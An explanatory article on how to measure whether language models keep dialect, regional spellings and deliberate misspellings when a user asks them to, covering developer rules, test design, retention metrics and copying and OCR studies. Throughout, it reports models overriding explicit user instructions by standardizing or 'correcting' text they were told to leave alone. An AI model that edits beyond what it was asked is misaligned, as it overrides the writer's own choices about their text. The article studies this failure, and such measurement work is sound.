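# Measuring whether language models keep nonstandard language when told to

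## What nonstandard forms are and what keeping them involves

A preservation instruction is an explicit request that an AI system keep certain forms in a text as the writer left them, such as "do not change my spelling". People who write in a dialect, use a regional spelling or misspell words on purpose give such instructions to chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, which learn to continue text from very large collections of writing and produce standard English by default. Testing a preservation instruction means finding out whether it overrides that default. No public benchmark appears to give models dialect text with a preservation instruction and score the result, so most evidence comes from tests of related requests, such as correcting grammar with as few changes as possible.

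Suppose a writer in Nairobi pastes this invitation into a chat assistant:

> We are having party on 13 June at the community centre. It will be so much funnnn. There will certianly be food.

The party has since moved to 20 June. The writer mentions this and adds: "fix the date, do not change my spelling".

### Errors and choices

Apart from the date, the invitation differs in four places from the American English that a model would most likely write. In "having party" the writer leaves out "a". *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) records the same omission as a feature of Kenyan English, with the example "All I wish you is happy stay". The omission belongs to a variety, a form of a language used in a region or by a group. "Centre" is regional too, but its variety is a national standard with its own dictionaries, and a British editor would object to "center".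 The writer stretched "funnnn" for effect, not to follow a regional norm. In "certianly" the writer swapped two letters, most likely while typing fast.

For testing purposes, all four forms are nonstandard because they differ from what a model would normally write. This is the only reason "centre" is included. The term "nonstandard" implies no judgement of quality. Fleisig and colleagues, following the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, describe "standard" language as an idealisation modelled on writing, which no real community speaks. Standardization is when a model replaces one of these forms with its default, and whether this helps the writer depends on which of the four it replaces.

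Here, an error is a form the writer would change on noticing it, and a choice is a form the writer would restore if someone else changed it. Both definitions depend on the writer, so the text alone doesn't settle which one a form is. The missing "a" could be Kenyan grammar or a slip by someone who normally writes the article (the same sentence includes it in "the community centre"). A novelist might want "certianly" in a careless character's letter, and "centre" would be a mistake in a manuscript for an American publisher.

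Researchers who study spelling face the same limit. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, sort respellings into those that reflect pronunciation ("workin", "baaaad"), those that have no spoken counterpart and are probably intentional ("funnnn", "wknd", "l8"), and those that are probably accidental ("certianly", or "shpuld", which swaps in a neighbouring key). They warn that nobody can establish a writer's intention from text alone. Readers can still guess. If an invitation dropped articles in every sentence, a slip would be an unlikely explanation. But that guess relies on what similar writers usually mean, and only the writer knows what was intended in this case.

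The instruction does not fully settle what to keep. Read literally, "do not change my spelling" covers "centre", "funnnn" and also "certianly", which the writer would probably want corrected. It does not cover the missing "a", which is a matter of grammar, but that should stay missing because the writer asked only for a new date. The safest response is therefore to change only "13" to "20", perhaps with a note underneath about the typing error.

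### What a spelling conveys to readers

Respelling a word changes how readers judge the text and its writer, so standardizing the spelling loses information. Nguyen and Rosseel built 70 pairs of short tweets that differed only in whether one word was spelled conventionally. In September 2023, they collected ratings from 217 people born in the UK whose first language was English. On a scale from 0 (very informal) to 100 (very formal), the conventional versions averaged 66.2 and the respelled ones 22.0. On a similar scale for how careful the writer seemed, the averages were 74.8 and 32.8. The raters also judged the writers of the conventional tweets to be older, with an average perceived age of 33.3, compared with 22.4 for the respelled ones.

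Ratings of formality and carefulness don't always move together, which helps distinguish errors from choices. "I'm available today" scored 67 for formality and 78 for carefulness. When the researchers swapped two letters in it, formality fell to 45 and carefulness fell further, to 26. Raters judged "2day will be better" highly informal but still moderately careful. On average, then, readers do seem to distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices. A model that changes "certianly" to "certainly" removes an impression of haste, but if it also changes "funnnn" to "fun", it makes the invitation more formal than its writer intended.

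The raters knew that the study was about spelling, and the researchers underlined the word in question, so the figures describe reactions to a spelling that people have noticed, not how often they would notice it. The raters also agreed only loosely on how much any particular respelling mattered, so an editor, human or otherwise, cannot reliably predict how a given reader will react to "funnnn". Nguyen and Rosseel correlated the gap between each rater's two scores for a pair with the average gap among the other raters; the correlation was 0.39 for formality, 0.42 for carefulness and 0.25 for age.

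Dialect grammar can have more serious consequences for a writer than a playful spelling. Fleisig and colleagues point to research on discrimination against speakers of nonstandard varieties in housing, employment, education and criminal justice. One writer will want Kenyan grammar removed from a job application, while another will resent a model that removes it from a letter to a cousin. Always keeping or always correcting dialect would fail one of them, so an explicit instruction deserves a lot of weight.

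### Why a copied text is written again

When an assistant returns the invitation with a new date, it has usually written out the whole invitation again because of how language models produce text.

Software first splits the prompt, including the invitation, into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words but sometimes fragments or single characters. A common word like "food" is usually one token, while a rare string like "certianly" usually takes several. Petrov and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Nguyen and Rosseel cite, found that text in certain language varieties splits into more tokens and so costs more to process. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the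 model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

When the output has reached "There will cert", the original invitation earlier in the prompt makes "ian" a likely continuation, because the model has learned to follow earlier text when asked to copy it. Nearly everything in its training data makes "ain" likely instead. The stronger influence determines the spelling. A similar conflict occurs at "centre", at "funnnn" and at the gap where "a" would normally stand.

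The longer a text is, the less likely a model is to reproduce it exactly. The probability of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. If, for illustration, each nonstandard form had a 99% chance of surviving, independently of the others, all four forms in the invitation would survive about 96% of the time. All the forms in a short story with a hundred of them would survive only about 37% of the time. Real forms are not independent, because each one the model keeps or standardizes becomes part of the text it continues from.

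Some writing and coding tools avoid this by having the model produce only a description of the edit, such as "replace 13 June with 20 June", which an ordinary program applies to the stored text. The rest of the document never passes through the model's output and so cannot change, though the model still has to identify the right place. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which method the tester used. In a plain chat, the model normally regenerates the whole text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants every variable renamed in a Python file too long for one message. The recommended response is to write out the full file in instalments, so the model regenerates every line even though the user wanted only some names changed. The document marks an abridged version as a violation.

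### Four tasks in which forms can disappear

What counts as keeping a form depends on what else the user has asked for.

Copying is the simplest case. The user wants the text returned unchanged, perhaps inside a table or after a heading, so every character must match, even in a misspelling like "Certianly". The model doesn't need to judge whether anything is an error, and a program can check the result by comparing two strings.

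Correcting text again requires judgement about which forms are errors. If the Nairobi writer asks an assistant to fix the typing errors and leave the dialect alone, "certianly" has to change while "centre" and "funnnn" have to stay. A model can fail by missing the typing error or by overcorrecting, which means changing something that was not an error or that the user had asked to keep. A model that changes nothing never overcorrects, but it leaves every typing error in place. The missing "a" is still hard to classify, and the best response is probably to leave it and ask the writer.

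When a user asks for a rewrite, the model can drop some nonstandard forms without disobeying the instruction to keep them. A user might want the invitation shorter or warmer, but in the same voice. If the model cuts the sentence about fun, "funnnn" legitimately goes with it. The model should leave forms unchanged in the wording it keeps and follow the writer's habits in any new wording, so that a new sentence about decorations has "colourful" and not "colorful". The writer dropped one article and kept another within a dozen words, so there is no exact answer to how many articles the new sentences should drop. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a rewrite has kept the voice, and comparing strings will not settle the disagreement.

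When the user asks for new text, such as a reply to the invitation in Kenyan English, there is no original to preserve, so the model has to supply the nonstandard forms itself. It has to use them where a writer of that variety would, and at a believable rate. The reply is a caricature if it has too many of them and is in the model's default English if it has too few. Without such a request, chatbots mostly answer dialect in standard English, as Fleisig and colleagues found with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

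The request about the date combines two of these tasks. The model has to make one correction, which the writer has already supplied, and copy everything else. This is about as easy as a preservation instruction can be, and a model that fails it has standardized text it had no reason to change.

### What developers say about edits nobody asked for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule that nearly covers this case. Its section "Avoid overstepping" tells a model that is asked to transform a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, to change only what the user or developer asked it to change. Both worked examples are code. In the first, a developer wants type labels added to a short function meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function probably has a bug, because it starts its search from zero and so returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The correct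 response adds the labels and leaves the bug in place, and fixing the bug counts as a violation. In the second, the same request comes from a person in a chat, and the model should still leave the bug but point it out below the code. If the same rule were applied to the invitation, the assistant would keep "certianly" and mention it afterwards.

The rule against overstepping can conflict with another part of the same document, a guideline called "Be clear and direct." It calls for correct spelling, grammar and punctuation in responses and any content embedded in them, which would seem to include a returned invitation. OpenAI does not specify there whose spelling counts as correct. On paper, the rule against overstepping takes precedence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec has five levels of authority, and guidelines are at the lowest. The rule against overstepping is one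 level higher, and a user's explicit instruction can also override a guideline. OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, and its notes on those updates list no change to either rule.

Anthropic relies more on interpretation. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Their example of reading too liberally is a user who wants help with the flow of an essay and gets substantive edits to its content. That example does not quite cover spelling, because a model can standardize every word of an essay without changing its content. Other parts of the passage are more relevant. The model should respect a user's right to decide about things within the user's purview, and it should observe unstated preferences, such as staying in the programming language already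 in use. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them, and it should ask when there is real ambiguity.

Neither company mentions dialect or regional spelling in these passages. OpenAI does address regional speech in its rules for voice conversations. The model should not change its accent unless the user asks, and when it does, the content and vocabulary should stay the same. Applied to writing, that would be a fairly exact preservation rule, but OpenAI states it only for audio and video.

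Both developers also say these documents describe how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec is partly a target and does not claim that its models already behave this way perfectly, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. A model that changes "centre" to "center" after the writer has asked it not to therefore fails its developer's standard, and only tests can show how often that happens.

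## How a preservation test is built and scored

A tester has to give the model the same text with and without the preservation instruction, because a model that returns an invitation with "centre" intact might have kept the word without being told to. The tester chooses texts, marks the forms that should survive, writes prompts that differ only in the instruction, runs each prompt several times and scores the outputs.

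### Finding suitable text

The text should come from people who write in the variety. Many dialect datasets instead start from standard English and convert it by rule, which can produce a caricature. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native speakers, linguists where possible, how common certain grammatical features are in their own varieties. The features came from eWAVE, an atlas of English dialect grammar that many converters rely on, and the speakers' ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of them. Irish annotators objected to "thou", which one converter had put into a question about storing bed sheets. A model that removes "thou" from that question has corrected a bad imitation of Irish English, so the edit is poor evidence of how the model treats real Irish English.

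Letters and social media are better sources. Fleisig and colleagues took Kenyan and Indian English from social letters in a research corpus and Singaporean English from text messages. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses 17,479 tweets, each paired with a standard English version written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which shows testers roughly what standardization would look like. Three native speakers judged whether the two versions had the same meaning for a sample of 2,000 tweets, and all three gave the same answer in 91.3% of cases. However, tweets are short and informal, and the underlying corpus identifies African American writers only indirectly, from their location and contacts.

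In fiction, unlike in letters and tweets, we can be nearly certain that the writer meant the spelling. In *Examining Language Modeling Assumptions Using an Annotated Literary Dialect Corpus*, Messner and Lippincott (2024) present 4,032 respelled words from nineteenth-century American literature, such as "aftah" for "after" and "hoonters" for "hunters", each with its standard form and the sentence around it. For an earlier version of the corpus, described in their *Pairing Orthographically Variant Literary Words to Standard Equivalents* (2024), software flagged unusual words in books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Messner decided by hand which were real variants.

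Messner later gave each word one of 31 dialect labels, based on the group the novelist meant the character to belong to. The most common label is "backwoods", with 1,726 words, followed by African American, with 653. A model that keeps "aftah" is therefore keeping a novelist's portrayal of speech, which may not match how any speaker would write. The books are also old and free online, so models have probably trained on them and may reproduce some lines from memory, which would inflate their scores.

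Messner and Lippincott also made artificial errors from the standard words in the same corpus, for example by swapping two letters of "circus" to get "icrcus". They did this to study how small language models represent different kinds of misspelling, but a preservation test could use such errors too. A model that keeps "aftah" and corrects "icrcus" is treating deliberate spellings and errors differently, while a model that changes both is probably just standardizing. For real mistakes, a test could use the earlier paper's 4,757 hand-corrected samples from stories by learners of English.

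### Marking what should survive

The tester then lists every form the model should keep, with its position and the default form most likely to replace it. Software can find distinctive words and spellings by searching the text for entries in a lexicon. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, compiled 108 such markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, including "prepone" (to move to an earlier time) and "do the needful". The search misses any form that isn't in the lexicon, and some entries are ambiguous. For example, the list includes "kindly" as a marker of politeness in Indian English, but Americans use it too.

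Grammar is harder to search for because the nonstandard form can be a missing word. In "having party", the tester has to mark the gap between the two words. Fleisig and colleagues solved this by having two reviewers check every text and reply for ten features of the variety. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement.

It also helps to record each form's type, at least separating spelling, vocabulary and grammar as Oh and colleagues do, because a single total can hide large differences between types. When Navneet and colleagues asked models to make texts more professional, the models removed 37.1% of the regional vocabulary but 71.5% of the politeness markers, such as "Respected sir".

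### Writing and repeating the prompts

Four prompts would be enough for the invitation. All of them include the request for the new date, and the first includes nothing else. The second adds a general instruction, such as "keep my style". The third names the forms, as in "do not change my spelling or add missing articles". The fourth adds an example of a different text with one detail corrected and its regional spellings kept. The example should not contain any of the forms under test, because the model could copy them from it.

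Comparing these prompts helps explain why a model fails. If the third works much better than the second, the model could keep the forms but did not treat missing articles as part of "style". If even the fourth makes little difference, either the model's default to standard English is very strong or the model cannot produce the forms.

The conditions should be identical except for the instruction. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, a study of code repair, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) did this by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the request. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) applies the same idea to personal narratives, with a voice-preserving prompt as one of three conditions.

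The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal, so each instruction needs several paraphrases. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) tested how well models translate dialect into the standard language under 21 different prompts. One of Meta's Llama 4 models had an average accuracy of 0.217, with a standard deviation of 0.211. Testing with only one of those prompts could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the model's average accuracy.

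Each prompt also needs several runs, because the software normally picks tokens partly at random. Navneet and colleagues fixed the random seed and generated one output for each combination of text, model and prompt. This makes their results easier to reproduce, but it does not measure how often the same request would produce a different result.

### Counting what happened

Suppose a tester marks 40 forms across ten short texts and asks a model to tidy the layout of each, with and without a preservation instruction. These figures are invented:

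| What happened to the 40 forms | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Survived unchanged | 12 | 34 |
| Replaced by the standard form | 22 | 4 |
| Lost because the model cut the passage | 6 | 2 |

The retention rate is the share of marked forms that survive unchanged. Here it rises from 30% (12 of 40) to 85% (34 of 40). The instruction effect is the difference between these two rates, 55 percentage points.

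The share of the gap closed compares this effect with the most that the instruction could have achieved:

> share of gap closed = (retention with instruction − retention without) ÷ (100% − retention without)

Without the instruction the model lost 70% of the forms. The instruction raised the share it kept by 55 percentage points, closing 55/70 of the gap, or 79%. Measuring the effect as a share of the gap makes models with different defaults easier to compare. A model that keeps 80% of the forms by default and 95% when told to gains only 15 points, but it closes 75% of its gap, so it responds to the instruction about as well as the first model. The measure becomes erratic when a model keeps nearly all the forms by default. A rise from 39 of 40 forms to all 40 closes 100% of the gap by adding just one form, which is a good reason to publish the raw counts too.

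Only the second row of the table shows standardization. If the tester excludes the passages the model cut, retention is 12 out of 34 (35%) without the instruction and 34 out of 38 (89%) with it. Excluding them is fairer when the user asked for a shorter text, and including them is fairer when the user wanted a copy.

Forty forms is a small sample. If the forms were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 18% to 45% without the instruction and from 71% to 93% with it. The difference would be convincing, but neither rate would be precise. The actual uncertainty is larger, because a model that standardizes one form in a text is likely to standardize the forms near it. Running the same ten texts again doesn't remove this problem. The tester needs more texts, and should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts rather than individual forms.

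Retention also doesn't measure nonstandard forms that the model adds. For example, the missing article in "having party" might lead a model to drop "the" before "community centre" as well. Fleisig and colleagues counted a feature as introduced if it appeared in a reply but not in the message that prompted it. GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced features only of standard American and British English. It was replying to messages, so a model explicitly told to preserve dialect might behave differently.

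Markers that a model adds can hide the ones it deletes. Navneet and colleagues calculate erasure by subtracting the output's marker count from the original's, then dividing by the original's count. Read literally, this formula gives zero erasure if a model deletes "do the needful" and adds a "kindly" that wasn't in the original. Matching each marker to its own place in the text avoids this problem.

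Excess edit distance covers the rest of the document. It is based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that will turn one text into another. Zhu and colleagues divide this number by the length of the longer text, which gives a distance *d*, and then compare the model's edit with the smallest correct one:

> excess edit distance = *d*(original, model's version) − *d*(original, smallest correct version)

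The invitation has 22 words. Changing "13" to "20" is one substitution, so the smallest correct edit has a distance of 1/22, or 0.05. A model that also inserts "a" and standardizes "centre", "funnnn" and "certianly" makes five changes and returns 23 words, so its distance is 5/23, or 0.22. Its excess over the smallest correct edit is 0.17.

Zhu and colleagues count code tokens instead of characters, so changing a long name counts no more than changing a short one. A tester working with prose can count words for the same reason. The researchers also know the smallest correct edit in advance because they planted the bugs themselves, and a tester can do the same by planting a wrong date. Their measure matched programmers' judgements of which repair was more faithful in 96.9% of the cases where the programmers had a clear preference. Readers of prose may disagree with it more often, because it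 counts changing "centre" to "center" as one word, the same as changing the party's date to the wrong day.

A model that returned the invitation unchanged would score perfectly on retention, so the tester also has to score the requested edit. *WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word documents, scores the requested edit separately from the preservation of everything else. The preservation check fails if there is a single difference in the other content it covers.

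### Who or what does the scoring

Exact matching requires the fewest resources and is the easiest method to reproduce. A program checks whether each marked form appears where it should. This is enough for copying, but it can be too strict for new text because many dialect words have no single accepted spelling. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) uses exact matching to score words in the dialect of Mainz, so a model gets no credit for a recognisable word if its spelling differs from the reference.

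Exact matching can also count a word as preserved when the rewriting around it has changed what it conveys. Navneet and colleagues describe cases of "false preservation", in which "kindly" stays in the text but deference to a superior becomes ordinary politeness. By their count, such cases rose from 8% to 23% when they gave Mistral-7B a preservation prompt.

Variety classifiers, programs that estimate which variety a text belongs to, are most useful for new text, where there is no original to compare. A classifier scores the text as a whole, so it cannot show which forms are missing, and a few conspicuous words might be enough for a high score. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) identifies this as a problem for evaluating dialect, because a test has to distinguish real dialect from standard language with a few dialect words added.

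A model judge is a language model that reads the output and answers questions about it. It can recognise a paraphrase or grammatical pattern that a string search would miss, but it may have the same default as the model it judges. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated non-native speakers' writing lower than native speakers' writing, although they had no information about the writers. Native Japanese raters did the same. If a tester asks a model judge which version of a text is better written, standardization may raise the score.

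Evidence from reward models, which score answers while developers train an assistant, is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 of them pairs of texts in mainstream American English and African American English. When rule-based software had converted the mainstream text into dialect, all 17 preferred the mainstream version. When people had written both versions, six preferred the mainstream one, nine preferred the dialect and two showed no significant preference. The first result may partly reflect awkward writing, since speakers had rated the output of one of the two conversion tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The second result is also limited, because the human-written texts were not answers to anything and the reward models had to score them without the usual prompt.

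Judges can also fail to recognise a variety. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on identifying nine varieties of English, and even the best were right about 70% of the time. They tended to mistake Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British, and none reached 40% accuracy on Canadian English.

A tester can check a judge by giving it pairs of original and standardized texts with known answers. People should also review some of its decisions, as linguists did with a random subset of outputs for *P3B3* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark. Navneet and colleagues used a model to check their automatic marker counts and found 89% agreement. This is weaker support than human review because two automatic methods can make the same mistake.

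Native speakers are the best judges of whether a text sounds natural, but they do not always agree. In the study of African American tweets, all three speakers agreed on 87.0% of the original tweets and 79.6% of the versions that a model had translated into standard English and back. *DiaLLM* (2026) uses two native or near-native speakers for each of its three dialects, so there is no majority when they disagree.

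For most preservation tests, a program should check the marked forms, and native speakers should judge any new text the model writes. A model judge can score more texts once the tester has compared its answers with the speakers' answers.

### Ruling out other explanations

Some models rewrite everything, so to find out whether a model changes dialect more than standard language, the tester also gives it a standard-language version of the same texts under the same prompts and tracks the corresponding words. Without an instruction, the model in the invented example kept 30% of the nonstandard forms. If it kept 90% of the corresponding standard words, 60 points of the loss would be specific to the nonstandard forms. If it kept only 35%, the problem would be heavy rewriting in general. Pairs like those made from the African American tweets suit this control well.

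The tester also needs to know whether the model can produce the form at all, because a model's failure to use a word it does not know is no evidence that it prefers the standard. For a spelling, asking the model to copy one short sentence is enough. For new text, *Meenz bleibt Meenz* provides a suitable check. It gave models a definition in standard German and asked for the matching Mainz word. It then repeated the test with English definitions and English words, which helps to show whether a model is struggling with the dialect or with the task.

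A human editor's version shows how much change the request requires. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, with five kinds of instruction, two of which asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

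This comparison has two flaws as a control for preservation. The students were revising their own work and could change whatever they liked, whereas an editor working for someone else would have less freedom. The expert comments also covered claims and evidence, so a model told to correct only the grammar was also given advice to change the content. A better control would give professional editors the same prompt that the models receive.

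### The closest thing to a dedicated benchmark

Most dialect benchmarks test abilities other than preservation. *EnDive* (2025) translates 12 language-understanding tasks into five dialects to measure how well models handle them. Oh and colleagues test whether models can identify a dialect and choose a reply that suits it. A model could do well on both and still standardize every text a user asked it to edit.

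Navneet and colleagues come closest to a preservation benchmark. They gave five open models 1,490 texts, 951 in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and the rest in American English. The first prompt asked for a more professional and grammatically correct text, the second for better clarity and grammar, and the third for the same as the second "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions". Average erasure was 11.6% under the first prompt and 8.2% under the third, a relative reduction of 29%.

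That comparison overstates the effect of the preservation instruction, because the first prompt also asked for a professional tone. The second prompt is a much closer match for the third. Erasure under the second prompt was 9.3%, so adding the preservation clause reduced erasure by about 12% in relative terms.

The low averages are also misleading. Under the first prompt, the average erasure rate was 11.6%, but the models erased 53.1% of all markers. This is probably because many texts had no markers to lose. The 1,490 texts contain only 624 markers in total, and the average for each prompt covers all 7,450 outputs, one for each text from each of five models. Texts without markers therefore seem to count as perfectly preserved, even though the paper's definition excludes them. The marker-by-marker figures cover only the first prompt, so they cannot show how much the preservation instruction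 helped.

The five models also have only seven or eight billion parameters each, and no native speakers scored the outputs. The third prompt protects "regional expressions", which could reasonably exclude spelling. No public benchmark appears to test whether current frontier models keep authentic dialect text intact when told not to change the spelling.

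## Copying a text exactly as written

Copying is the strictest test of whether a model can leave a text unchanged, because every character has a known right answer. Most of the evidence comes from transcription, in which a system turns a picture of a page into text. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software works mainly from the shapes of letters. Historians increasingly use vision-language models instead, which accept images as well as text. Both kinds of system can misread a smudged letter, but a language model may also change a clearly legible "certianly" to the likelier "certainly". A transcription test therefore has to separate misreading from standardization, a problem that doesn't arise when a user pastes in text.

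### Word and character error rates

The word error rate is the Levenshtein distance between the copy and the original, counted in words and divided by the length of the original:

> word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the original

The character error rate applies the same formula to characters.

Suppose a model copies the Nairobi invitation but writes "a party", "center", "fun" and "certainly". It has substituted three words and added one, so its word error rate is 4/22, or 18%. Its character error rate, counting spaces, is 9/112, or 8%. Both rates fall as more ordinary text surrounds the nonstandard forms. If the invitation were part of a 1,000-word newsletter that the model otherwise copied perfectly, the word error rate would be 0.4%, even though the model had standardized all four forms and the retention rate was zero.

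### When the text is already in the prompt

Language models can fail to copy text exactly even when no image is involved. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a passage in a long document and reproduce it exactly. Three open models with four to eight billion parameters got an average of 52% of the passages right across legal contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings resembling security keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest frontier model in the study, got 56% right on the contracts. Some of these failures came from stopping too early or too late, not from changing the spelling. Training on examples of the task raised the small models' average to 91%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out what to return.

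At each step, the researchers measured how far the model's score for the correct token exceeded its score for the strongest alternative. The gap was usually large, and errors clustered where it was small. In one random string, a model changed a capital P to lowercase and copied everything around it correctly. The study did not test nonstandard spelling, which probably narrows the gap too, because the standard spelling is a strong alternative.

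### Pages altered on purpose

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models transcribe unlikely words or replace them in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. They took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters and turned each text into a sharp, single-page image. They altered the English words in three ways. Scrambling shuffled the letters inside a word, so "standard" became "sdanartd". Look-alike substitution swapped letters for others with similar shapes ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaced the whole word with arbitrary letters ("xkpmewqi"). The altered text was the correct answer, so a model that wrote "standard" made an error. They also tested an unaltered version of each page to measure how well the model read ordinary text.

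Fifteen systems transcribed the pages without any instruction about errors. On English pages with scrambled words, the word error rate of Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, was 0.17 percentage points higher than on clean pages. The increase was 1.94 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, 3.31 for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-4B and 6.90 for InternVL3.5-4B, another open model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an increase of only 0.13 points, so large increases are not inevitable for language models. Accuracy on clean pages was a poor predictor of this increase. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but scrambled words raised Qwen3.5-4B's error rate by 2.29 points.

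The researchers then sorted the errors that each system made on scrambled words. Tesseract and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word. Restored words made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 59% of those made by olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for documents. The paper describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but its table has no category for correct copies, and olmOCR-2-7B got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong. Even with no instruction, both models copied most of the scrambled words correctly. olmOCR-2-7B therefore seems to have restored about 3% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini less than 1%.

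Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages. On pages with scrambled words, it got 3.95% of the scrambled words and 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong. About 93% of the words were unaltered, so they account for roughly nine-tenths of the extra errors. Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the restored words have a common cause, but they classified only the errors on altered words. The rise in a model's error rate therefore does not measure how often it corrected something.

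### Which words a model restores

A smaller experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B gives a better idea of which altered words a model is likely to change back. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked the model to read only that word. It restored the original 4.9% of the time when they had scrambled the word, 6.0% when they had used look-alike letters, and never when the letters were random. Among the scrambled words, it restored 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the longer ones.

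The researchers also compared the model's internal activity for each scrambled word with its activity for the original. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of the sample where the two patterns were most alike. At several stages of processing, the model gave more weight to the highlighted part of the image when the word was altered, so it is unlikely that the model simply missed the change.

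The model may still correct nonstandard spellings of long words despite these results. It restored words most often when the altered version still resembled the original. Scrambling a nine-letter word can move seven letters and make it hard to recognise, but "certianly" is one swap away from "certainly", and many real misspellings and regional spellings are similarly close to the standard form.

Strengthening a model's knowledge of language can make its copying worse. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to imitate a text-only model, to recover language skills it had lost while learning to handle images. It regained those skills, but it scored 17% lower on a test of reading text in images than a model trained on the same data without the imitation. The researchers examined 172 cases that only the comparison model got right. In some,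 the imitating model had turned a meaningless string into a word, such as "PEAEC" into "peace". In others, it had rounded a number, shortened a name or taken the answer from the wrong part of the page.

Simple text recognition barely declined in that experiment, and most of the loss came from questions about forms and other structured documents. The model also had only 460 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant. Still, the researchers varied the influence of language knowledge while keeping the training data the same. Comparisons between OCR programs and language models cannot isolate that influence, because the two differ in many other ways.

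### Adding an instruction not to correct

Lee and colleagues also tested a preservation instruction on two of their models, using English pages. In the longer prompt, they warned the model that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told it to transcribe everything as it appeared and not to "correct or fix any words". In a further condition, they kept this instruction and turned on the model's reasoning mode.

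The table gives the word error rate on clean pages, then the percentage points that each kind of alteration added to that rate. The last column is the total error rate on pages with scrambled words.

| Model and prompt | Clean pages (%) | Added by scrambling | Added by look-alikes | Added by random letters | Total, scrambled pages (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, plain request | 0.29 | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 | 2.33 |
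| Qwen3-VL-4B, told not to correct | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, told not to correct, reasoning on | 0.29 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain request | 0.25 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, told not to correct | 0.34 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, told not to correct, reasoning on | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1.51 |

The instruction reduced the added error for both models and all three kinds of alteration. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error added by scrambling fell by almost half, from 2.04 to 1.07 points. But the model's error rate on clean pages more than doubled, from 0.29% to 0.66%, and the added error is measured from that higher baseline. The total error on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. On pages with random letters, the total fell by only a tenth.

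An English page in this test had about 600 words, so for Qwen3-VL-4B the instruction prevented three or four errors on a page with scrambled words and caused about two on a clean page. Adding it would help when copying a story full of dialect, but adding it to every document would sometimes make the copy slightly worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model more conservative. It may also lead the model to treat ordinary words as typos, but this is hard to know because the researchers did not break down the errors on clean pages.

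The size of this trade-off is uncertain. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages returned to 0.29%, although the model produced no reasoning text that could explain the improvement. In the main comparison, the same model given the same plain request showed an increase of 3.31 points on scrambled pages rather than 2.04, a difference larger than the effect of the instruction. The direction of the effect is more convincing because it was the same in all six comparisons.

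The experiment still doesn't show how many altered words the models kept because of the instruction. The researchers did not report how often the models restored words after being told not to, and most of the original increase came from errors elsewhere on the page.

### Historical spelling

Unlike scrambled words, the unusual spellings in historical documents were really used, and historians often need them left as they are. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained two systems on about 195,000 images of printed lines, with transcripts that kept eighteenth-century spelling. They tested both on about 10,000 lines from other English books. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, had a character error rate of 0.60%, compared with 1.05% for TrOCR, a model built for text recognition.

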